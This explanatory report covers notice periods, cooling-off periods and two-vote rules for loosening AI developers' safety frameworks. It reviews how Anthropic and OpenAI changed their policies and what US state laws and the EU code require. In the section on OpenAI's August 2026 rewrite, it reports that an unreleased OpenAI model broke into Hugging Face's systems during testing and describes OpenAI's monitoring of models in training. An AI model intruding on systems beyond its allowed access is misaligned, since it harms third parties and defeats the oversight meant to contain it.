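# Notice periods, cooling-off periods and two-vote rules for weakening AI safety policies

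## What is a delay rule for weakening an AI safety policy?

A delay rule requires a waiting period between proposing a change and putting it into effect. Applied to AI, it would stop a company from publishing a safety policy one week and quietly weakening it the next. The company could still weaken the policy, but it would have to wait and, under most versions of the rule, tell the public what it planned to do. Similar rules exist in some national constitutions and in securities and merger law.

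In this report, a safety framework is an AI developer's published policy stating in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test new models for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Sixteen companies promised to write a safety framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that helped to invent the format.

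### What a safety framework contains

A framework usually starts from a threat, such as a person with basic scientific training using a model to make a biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, which describes the ability a model would need before that threat became realistic. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

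Next, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests, during training and before release, of how close a model is to a threshold. If the model is close, the developer must put safeguards in place. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Others limit what users can get out of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring among its measures.

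A framework can become expensive when the safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI's policy prohibits deploying a model at the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the Critical threshold it also requires safeguards during development. Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not mitigate the risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. An evaluation takes staff time and computing power, but a halt can hold up a finished product, so a company under pressure has the most reason to rewrite the clauses on halting.

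In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, a decision its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If a company never writes such a pause into its framework, it can end the pause without changing any policy, so a delay rule for policy changes would not apply.

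### Who can change a framework

The company that wrote an AI safety policy can weaken it. The procedures for doing so differ, and METR quotes most of them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the company's ordinary decision process. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before the company adopts them. Magic, a smaller developer, requires its board's approval to raise its thresholds, with input from outside advisers. None of the update clauses that METR quotes sets a minimum number of days between announcing a change and applying it.

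Anthropic has one of the more elaborate procedures. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The policy requires the Trust's approval for the choice of outside reviewers for the company's risk reports, but not for changes to the policy itself. The Trust's other powers are also limited, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi's reading of the company's filing for a public share sale.

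Anthropic has also changed its wording on publication. In the May 2025 version of its policy, it promised to update the public text before any change took effect, which guaranteed some notice, however short. In the July 2026 version, it promises to share the new text "prior to or on its effective date", so advance notice is no longer guaranteed.

Suppose a developer tests a finished model and finds that it has crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy, but the required safeguards are three months away. The developer can wait, release the model and break its promise, or change the promise. Changing the promise is quick, and afterwards the developer can truthfully claim to be following its policy. An outsider who can see this coming should discount the promise from the start, because it is least reliable in the one situation where the outsider would want to rely on it. Even years of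 compliance don't show that the promise is reliable if the policy never conflicted with anything the company wanted during that time.

A policy can still be useful even if its maker can rewrite it. Anthropic says its own policy was a "forcing function", meaning that public goals pushed teams to finish work they might otherwise have put off. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the broader claim that recruits choose an employer for a particular safety practice, rival companies hear about the practice and adopt it, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, dropping a practice hurts a company even where no rule forbids it. But his evidence is his own experience of recruiting for the company he runs, and the harm depends on people noticing the change. It may also come after the launch that the change made possible.

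Banning weakening altogether would not be sensible, because the science of testing models is young and some early promises turned out badly. Anthropic's first policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. The new requirement is weaker on paper, but it may well have produced better tests. Delay rules appeal to people who accept that some promises should be dropped but don't want a company to be able to drop them in a day.

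### Loosening, tightening and rewrites that do both

A loosening is a change that lets the developer do something the earlier version forbade, or skip something it required. A tightening does the reverse. Take an invented clause:

Version A: "We will not release a model above the biology threshold until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards for 30 days."

Version B: "We will not release a model above the biology threshold until our own staff have tested its safeguards for 30 days."

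Moving from A to B is a loosening, since the company may now release a model that no outsider has tested. The reverse is a tightening. The definition depends only on what the company is now allowed to do that it wasn't before, which a reader can check without knowing any biology. A loosening may still be wise, for example if the company's own staff are better at testing than any laboratory it could hire.

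Now suppose the company replaces version A with a clause requiring 90 days of testing by its own staff and publication of the results. Dropping outside testing loosens the policy, while tripling the testing period and publishing the results tighten it. No common unit exists for adding up these changes. A delay rule that applied whenever any single clause got looser would delay almost every rewrite, including many that improve safety overall. If the rule applied only to changes that weaken the policy on balance, someone would have to judge the balance, and a company could bundle one important loosening with several minor tightenings.

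In its July 2026 update, for example, Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see its risk reports in full, and set a minimum of 200 employees instead. The update also required the company to disclose when it had redacted the public version of a report, as its previous report had already done. Finally, it revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model has not crossed the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anyone who thought the old wording covered that case will see a loosening, but Anthropic presents the revision as a better statement of the threshold's purpose.

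A complete rewrite is even harder to classify. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and introduced regular public risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also points to added oversight, since the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, which is roughly the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway. Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the same rewrite as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Both descriptions can be accurate. It seems fair to call version 3.0 a loosening under the definition above, because it permits conduct that the previous version ruled out, but that doesn't settle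 whether the policy as a whole is worse.

A developer can also move promises from one document to another. Anthropic now keeps many of its safety goals in a separate roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and handles some legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. Calvin complains that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If a delay rule covered only the main policy, a developer could move a duty into another document, wait out the delay once, and then amend the duty whenever it liked.

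### Three kinds of delay rule

Three dates matter in any policy change: the day the company decides, the day it tells the public, and the day the new version takes effect. A delay rule requires a wait between at least two of these dates, and rules differ in which ones.

A notice period is the time between publishing a proposed change and the day it takes effect. For example, if a developer publishes a looser policy on March 1 and may not act on it until May 30, everyone outside the company has 90 days to read it. California's law on frontier AI instead requires developers to disclose a change after making it.

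A cooling-off period is a compulsory wait between making a decision and acting on it, whether or not anyone is told. Under such a rule, the board could vote on March 1, tell nobody, and apply the new policy from May 30, so outsiders might learn nothing until that day. The rule is meant to separate a decision from the circumstances that prompted it. An executive who must commit to a share sale months ahead has less to gain from what she knows that week. Similarly, a board that must decide months ahead to loosen its policy cannot loosen it in response to the previous night's test results.

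Double passage requires the same text to be approved twice, usually with an election between the votes. In constitutional law, a parliament passes an amendment, voters elect a new parliament, and the new parliament has to pass the identical wording. A company's version might have the board approve a looser policy before the annual election of directors and again after it. Unlike notice periods and cooling-off periods, this rule requires a second decision, so a proposal can fail because nobody brings it back or the new members don't want it.

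A rule can combine notice periods, cooling-off periods and two votes. For example, a board could vote twice on a change, 90 days apart, with the proposed text public throughout. Under any of these rules, the old policy stays in force during the wait, and the developer can keep releasing models that meet it. The delay also has to apply to changes to the delay rule itself. Otherwise, a company with a 90-day notice period in its framework could delete that requirement overnight and then weaken the rest of the policy without notice.

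### Delay is not a veto

A veto lets someone other than the developer block a change for as long as they object to it. Notice periods and cooling-off periods give nobody that power. Even if every critic, employee and government official objects, the developer can adopt the change exactly as planned once the period ends. A two-vote rule is closer to a veto because the second vote can fail, but if the same people vote both times, it only gives them a chance to change their minds.

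A delay can have nearly the same effect as a veto. Suppose a developer wants to loosen its policy to release a model that is already in testing, and a rival will release something better in two months. A three-month wait may then hurt the developer nearly as much as a refusal would, though it may do almost no harm if the developer has nothing waiting for release. Some legal systems add a real veto to the delay by letting a public body stop a transaction before the wait ends. That combination is stronger than a delay alone, so evidence that it works doesn't show that waiting works by itself.

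### Would the time be used, or only spent?

People who favour delay rules think critics, staff, customers and regulators would use the time to respond. Critics could compare the old and new texts line by line and explain publicly what the company had removed. Staff could object while the decision was still open, and some might threaten to leave. Customers who had relied on the old safeguards could ask for assurances in their contracts, and regulators could question the company. If Amodei is right that recruits and customers reward safety practices, a notice period would let them put pressure on the company before the weaker policy took effect. Even without critics, a company that knew it could not loosen its policy in the week of a launch would have to get its safeguards ready in time or announce months ahead that it didn't expect to.

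The opposing view is that a delay rule would only delay a determined company. The company would include the wait in its launch schedule and publish the looser policy early, on a quiet day. This is waiting it out, which means letting the required time pass and then making the change as first planned. People might post angrily for a week and then move on. On this view, the rule can do harm even when it fails to prevent a change. It would slow down sensible corrections, and it might lead companies to write vague policies from the start, since a vague promise seldom needs loosening. The company could even benefit by citing the notice period as proof that it had consulted the public.

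Both accounts describe plausible behavior by companies and the people around them. They differ on how often someone's actions during the wait make the developer no longer want the change, and on what happens when the developer already has a model waiting for release.

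## How have developers loosened their policies, and how much warning did they give?

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI loosened parts of its safety framework one day before it released a new model, and Anthropic loosened parts of its own eight days before a release. Anthropic loosened its policy much further in February 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite while preparing to launch its most capable model. Neither company's rules gave outsiders a fixed period to read a new text and object.

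### OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023, and called it a "living document" from the start. The second version, titled *Preparedness Framework*, replaced it on April 15, 2025. It gives no later effective date, so the new rules seem to have applied from the day the public first saw them. OpenAI released new models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day.

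Under the old framework, OpenAI tracked how well its models could persuade people, and a model's persuasive ability could count against releasing it. Version 2 dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to deal with persuasion through a ban on using its products for political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

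OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research, because building such weapons takes classified knowledge and hard-to-get materials. It cut back on safety drills in favour of continuous testing. And it added a competitor exception, which in some cases lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them.

Other parts of OpenAI's framework got stricter. AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, became its own category. OpenAI also promised safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, before any large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, advertised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025),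 Zach Stein-Perlman judged the new version better organised than the old one and much better on misalignment in models used inside the company. But he found that its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so he didn't consider it much of a commitment.

No launch obviously depended on the looser rules. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, publishing a draft three months early would have done the company little harm, and critics could have raised their objections about persuasion before the decision. Instead, Fortune (2025) reported those objections on April 16, when the new rules were already in force.

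### Anthropic's change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, applied once the company couldn't rule out that a model would give serious help to an amateur trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-3 included security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights.

Before May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures had to protect against its own employees too. On May 14, Anthropic changed its policy so that the measures no longer had to protect against any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", a group it called sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, on May 22, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced ASL-3 protections for it.

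Anthropic called the change minor, arguing that theft isn't a large part of the risk from amateurs making weapons. The same level covered models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, and Anthropic argued that the risks from those models don't depend on theft either. One objection is that people might steal a model for another reason, such as its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who would misuse it. A stolen model could also speed up AI research at a less careful developer.

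Whether the change was minor depends partly on how many employees it covered. Anthropic gave no number and didn't explain what counted as access. If access meant any ability to work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, the change might have covered much of the technical staff. Weaker protection against theft by employees also makes theft by outsiders easier, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account.

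Anthropic may also have breached its own policy before May 14, if its measures met the new standard but not the old one. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company couldn't rule out ASL-3 capabilities, or temporary restrictions if that security wasn't ready.

It may also have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep up. Or it could have changed the rule before deciding that the model needed ASL-3, though that would have left at most eight days between the decision and the release. Nobody outside the company could tell which had happened.

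Anthropic made this change with a launch pending. If it had needed to give 90 days' notice on May 14, it would have had to meet the old standard for the launch on May 22 or delay the model until August. A notice period would have mattered far more here than in OpenAI's case a month earlier.

### Can a last-minute change be a good one?

Anthropic's timing set off a public argument over whether a company should ever lower a standard just before it has to meet it. The case for allowing late changes is that a developer writing a rule long before the relevant model exists is partly guessing. Once the model is in testing, the company knows more about the risks, and even an unbiased judge might then choose a lower standard.

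On this view, voluntary policies are mainly useful for showing outsiders how a company is weighing the tradeoffs at a given moment. People who treat them as binding expect too much, and may even slow the move to binding rules. But the defence came with the concession that a company swayed by its launch date would make the same change at the same time, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

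The other side replied that a safety policy is useful largely because people can comment on it in advance and press for something better. If the company changes the policy at the last minute, nobody has time to understand the change and respond. A reasonable company might do this occasionally, but others should hold it against the company by default, especially if it doesn't explain the timing. The defender of late changes was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies state in their policies how they will make updates, perhaps with a period for public comment. Even a short period might help.

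In Anthropic's case, the appeal to better knowledge looks weak. Its stated reasons concerned whether theft matters to amateurs and to the automation of research. Neither depends on test results from Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic could probably have given both months earlier. It may have had an undisclosed reason, such as a late security assessment that found a gap. But that would be a poor reason to drop the old rule the same week, because the rule had just exposed a real weakness.

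### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened its policy much more in version 3.0, from February 2026. That version added the marginal-risk argument about rivals' models and dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

The marginal-risk argument had long been available, because developers were competing well before February 2026. Anthropic could have published a draft months ahead and still had all the information it needed for the decision. Its policy at the time required only that it update the public text before a change took effect, so posting the new version an hour early would have been enough.

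Anthropic has continued to amend the policy. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes since the previous report, including an updated threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

Nine months after giving up its pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so the loosening didn't make it indifferent to safety. But the looser policy lets the company decide when to pause and for how long, whereas earlier versions of the policy tied that decision to the state of its safeguards.

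### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI's second rewrite began with Astra, a model in testing. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

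On August 18, OpenAI responded to both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promising to "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had already started. OpenAI gave neither a draft nor a publication date, so the public knew a change was coming but couldn't yet compare the old and new rules.

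The plans OpenAI described were stricter than its existing practice. It now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model used tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. It estimated that monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

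OpenAI could do all of this without amending the framework, because a company is free to do more than it has promised. If a model reached the Critical threshold, Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development of it until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that threshold.

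OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model on September 1 and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later. The release came 27 days after the first warning on August 7, so a 30-day notice period starting that day would have ended after the launch.

This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its policy. It had only "expected" to update the framework first, and the halt was to last until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards. The clause didn't require it to specify them in the framework itself, and its September 1 announcement had a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. But OpenAI could therefore lift one of its strictest rules without amending the policy, so a delay rule that applied only to amendments would not have covered the decision.

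The replacement was slow to appear. On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In it, the company said it was still "working on a framework" for its new practices. That framework may be the promised rewrite or a companion to it. In November, OpenAI set out its safeguards for each stage from research to public release.

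It is therefore too early to say whether the rewrite will loosen or tighten OpenAI's policy. Most of the changes OpenAI has described would tighten it. But the new framework will probably replace the halt at the Critical threshold with conditions under which development can continue. If those conditions are weaker than the standard OpenAI would have had to meet under version 2, the new framework could loosen the policy's most important restriction while adding many smaller ones.

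### What developers promise about future changes

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little power to stop a change to the Preparedness Framework. Under version 2, the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says doesn't have the ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decisions. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but sets no deadline for publishing changes, before or after they take effect.

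In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company's lawyers oversee updates to the new framework, and material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its justifications within 30 days of the update, so the public could learn of a loosening up to a month after it took effect.

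Anthropic stopped guaranteeing advance notice in July 2026, but it keeps good records of what it has changed. A public page shows the edits between versions of its policy, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

Under one such goal, set on February 19, 2026, Anthropic aimed to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met the goal on October 6 and removed it from the roadmap on October 19. This kind of archive lets readers check afterwards whether the company kept a goal or weakened it, but doesn't let them object before the decision is made.

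Anthropic does give advance notice of other rule changes. In October 2026 it announced a new usage policy for its customers, including a ban on sustained and needless cruelty to its models that would take effect on November 12, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Customers had at least two weeks' notice. The difference is understandable, because customers need time to adjust to a new restriction, while Anthropic needs none to adjust to a looser restriction on itself. Still, the example suggests that publishing a policy before it takes effect isn't much of an administrative burden.

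### Telling a loosening from an update

The broadest evidence on weakened commitments comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion.

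The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not matching commitments a competitor has already made. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The scoring also involves judgement, and a benchmark from nuclear power may be demanding for a field this young.

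Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. Anthropic's May 2025 change is consistent with this, since outsiders couldn't establish whether the company had been in compliance even though it gave a reason for the change.

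A change log doesn't always make a loosening easy to spot. OpenAI included a twelve-entry change log with its April 2025 framework. In the entry on competitors, OpenAI says it is clarifying its focus on marginal risk and maintaining "responsible safeguards". It discloses only in the body of the document that it may now lower those safeguards. Readers have to compare the full texts to find such a change, which takes time and expertise.

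Vague wording is a bigger obstacle, because a company that has promised only to act "as appropriate" can lower its standards without editing the document, so it would never have to give notice. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

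## What do current laws say about when a change must be disclosed?

The three US state laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and Illinois, let a large developer publish a change to its safety framework up to 30 days after making it. None of them makes a developer wait before loosening its framework. They do require developers to follow their own frameworks, which could make a notice period binding on any company that wrote one in. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must show changes to a regulator within about a week, but the public may never see the full text.

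### The 30-day rule

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification "within 30 days".

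New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed an amended version in March 2026 that is much closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 30-day rule as California's law but requires somewhat more of the framework itself. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A more detailed framework would give readers more to compare when the developer changes it.

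The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July 2026. It repeats the 30-day rule, but developers don't need a framework under it until January 1, 2028. From then on they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor might discover a loosening that the developer never published, but this could happen many months after the change, and the developer then has another 30 days to publish the audit report.

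The three laws leave some doubt about when the 30 days begin. They could mean that a company "makes" a modification when its board votes, or when the new version takes effect. If the second reading is right, a board could vote in January for a change that takes effect in March, and the company could publish it in April. The two-month cooling-off period would then pass before the company had to tell anyone outside it.

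### Loosen, launch, publish

The invented clause from earlier required an outside laboratory to test a model's safeguards before release. The company now wants its own staff to do the testing.

| Day | What the company does | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adopts the looser clause, effective at once | The old framework |
| 1 | Releases the model | The old framework and a report on the model |
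| 30 | Publishes the new framework and its justification | The looser clause |

People could use the model for 29 days while the company still promised outside testing on its website. If SB 53 had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could have published its change on employee access as late as June 13, 22 days after it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI could have published its April 2025 rewrite 29 days after releasing o3 and o4-mini. Both companies published before the release, which gave more warning than the 30-day rule would have required.

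The model's transparency report could expose the change sooner. In all three states, a developer must publish this report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the developer did to fulfil its framework. In the example, the report on day 1 would have to disclose that no outside laboratory took part in the assessments, and anyone who compared it with the old framework would see the discrepancy.

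Other changes that weaken a policy would be harder to spot. A summary of risk assessments might not mention which employees the company's security measures protect against, so a change like Anthropic's could stay hidden until day 30. The developer can also redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Even the most revealing report can come out on the day of the launch, leaving no time to object beforehand.

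A company that weakens its safety policy only for models it uses internally may not have to publish a transparency report. New York and Illinois define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation. Developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but New York and Illinois exempt these summaries from their public records laws.

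Arguably, the timeline above would break the law anyway. SB 53 requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which suggests that it must comply with the version on its website. If so, the company could adopt the looser clause on day 0 but couldn't rely on it until publishing it. The counterargument is that the legislature gave developers 30 days to publish a modified framework because it expected some to start using it before publishing it. Neither reading creates a notice period, because even under the stricter one the company could publish the new clause and launch the model an hour later.

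The company would also have to be careful about what it said on day 1. All three states prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their own frameworks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company announced that it had "followed our safety framework" when readers could find only the old version, it would risk violating that prohibition. It could avoid the risk by publishing the new version early or saying less about its compliance.

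### What the EU's regulator sees

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code must include a changelog with every update to its framework, whether or not the change is material. The changelog must explain how and why the company made the change, along with a version number and a date.

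The company must then give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the unredacted update within five business days of "confirming" it. An update is confirmed once it has all the approvals the company's own procedures require. So the AI Office could still learn of a loosening after it takes effect, but normally within about a week. The Commission can also restrict models, a power the state laws don't give to the offices that receive developers' reports.

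One clause comes closer to a waiting period by requiring a company to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. If this applied to updates, a change made eight days before a release, like Anthropic's, would come too late for that model. But the clause appears among the rules for creating a framework, and the separate rules for updating one set no minimum gap before a release. The clause therefore probably doesn't stop a company from amending an existing framework the day before a release.

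The Code also limits what a company can change. Signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", so loosening one until it fell behind the best current practice would break their commitment. The AI Office would have to judge whether a framework had fallen behind.

A signatory has to tell the public much less than it tells the AI Office. It has to publish only a summary of its framework and updates, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only as far as this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. If the main benefit of a delay is that critics, staff and customers can respond, telling only the AI Office won't provide it.

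### Which changes count

The American 30-day rule applies only to a "material modification". New York and Illinois don't define this term, though they define many others, including "model weight" and "property". California's section on frameworks also uses the term without explaining it. The developer is therefore the first to decide whether its change is important enough to publish.

Anthropic called its disputed May 2025 change minor. Under SB 53, a company that sincerely considered a similar change minor could conclude that it had nothing to publish. The attorney general could disagree, but would first have to find out about the change.

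A developer can also keep its most important promises outside the document that the law covers. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so that policy may go beyond the legal requirements or otherwise differ from them. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company tests models and protects their weights.

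Anthropic's claim that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" seems too strong. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but the pledge was in the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic did publish the new policy, but by its account of how that policy relates to its compliance framework, the 30-day rule would have applied only if the company also had to change the framework.

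OpenAI similarly has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. If it loosened a promise that appears in both, it would probably have to amend both and publish the change to the governance framework within 30 days. For a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that the statutory rule didn't apply.

A state could contest that separation. New York and Illinois define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both seem to fit that definition, whatever the companies call them. The companies would reply that the law requires a framework and that each has designated one. That reply is plausible, and rejecting it might discourage companies from publishing voluntary promises at all.

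The rules on misleading statements also give some protection, because they cover what a developer claims about its "management of catastrophic risk" in any document. A company would risk violating them if it stopped following its voluntary policy but left the old text online. It could avoid this risk by openly replacing the text on the day of the change.

### Could a company make its own notice period binding?

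A developer could add this sentence to its statutory framework: "No loosening of this framework will take effect until 90 days after we publish it." There is a good argument that the promise would then be legally enforceable.

All three states require the framework to describe how the developer revisits and updates it, so a notice period would fit there. They also require the developer to comply with the framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." If a framework required more than ten days' notice, a developer that published a looser rule and released a model under it ten days later would have broken its framework and therefore the law.

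The last step is an inference, but it seems more likely right than wrong. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) confirms that large developers are liable under the RAISE Act for failing to comply with their frameworks, but it doesn't discuss promises about future amendments. The 30-day rule sets a deadline for disclosure and doesn't grant a right to ignore the framework's own amendment procedure. A company might still argue that the law lets it amend its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the result within 30 days.

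As with any delay rule, the 90-day notice period would also have to apply to changes to the notice clause itself. If the company wrote that it "expects to provide" notice, a court would have little to enforce. The duty to comply would probably not cover a notice period that appears only in the voluntary policy, for the reasons above.

The same approach could work under the EU Code, since signatories must describe their process for updates and commit to following it. But a company would have to decide when an update counted as confirmed. If final approval came at the end of the 90 days, the AI Office might not be entitled to see the change until then.

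A company that writes a notice period into its framework takes on a legal risk that its competitors don't have, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. Commenters on tlevin's forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised a related worry that penalties for misleading statements would encourage companies to talk less about catastrophic risk. The author replied that the law also requires companies to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. That reply doesn't resolve the worry for notice periods, because no state requires a framework to contain one.

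### Penalties and proposed laws

California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York originally set its limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smallest company covered takes in more than the maximum first penalty in a day. If a 90-day wait would make a developer miss an important launch, it might rationally pay the fine.

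Only the attorney general can bring these cases, so users and rival companies can't sue under the laws. The penalty sections provide only for payments of money, not for orders to hold back a model. New York's and Illinois's framework duties haven't begun, so of the three states, only California can currently penalise a developer for breaking its own framework.

The threat of enforcement may still matter more than the fine, because a finding that a company broke the law would probably hurt it more with recruits and customers than a complaint about a broken promise. California and Illinois also protect certain safety staff who report violations, so an employee who saw the company ignoring its notice period could go to the attorney general. New York's law has no such protection.

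On May 15, 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act amendments, introduced two more bills that would go further. S10456 would require the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. S10373 would require outside verifiers to check each year whether developers had followed their frameworks and to identify clauses too vague to assess. Neither bill would require developers to give notice before loosening their frameworks, although the office could conceivably make a notice period one of its minimum standards.

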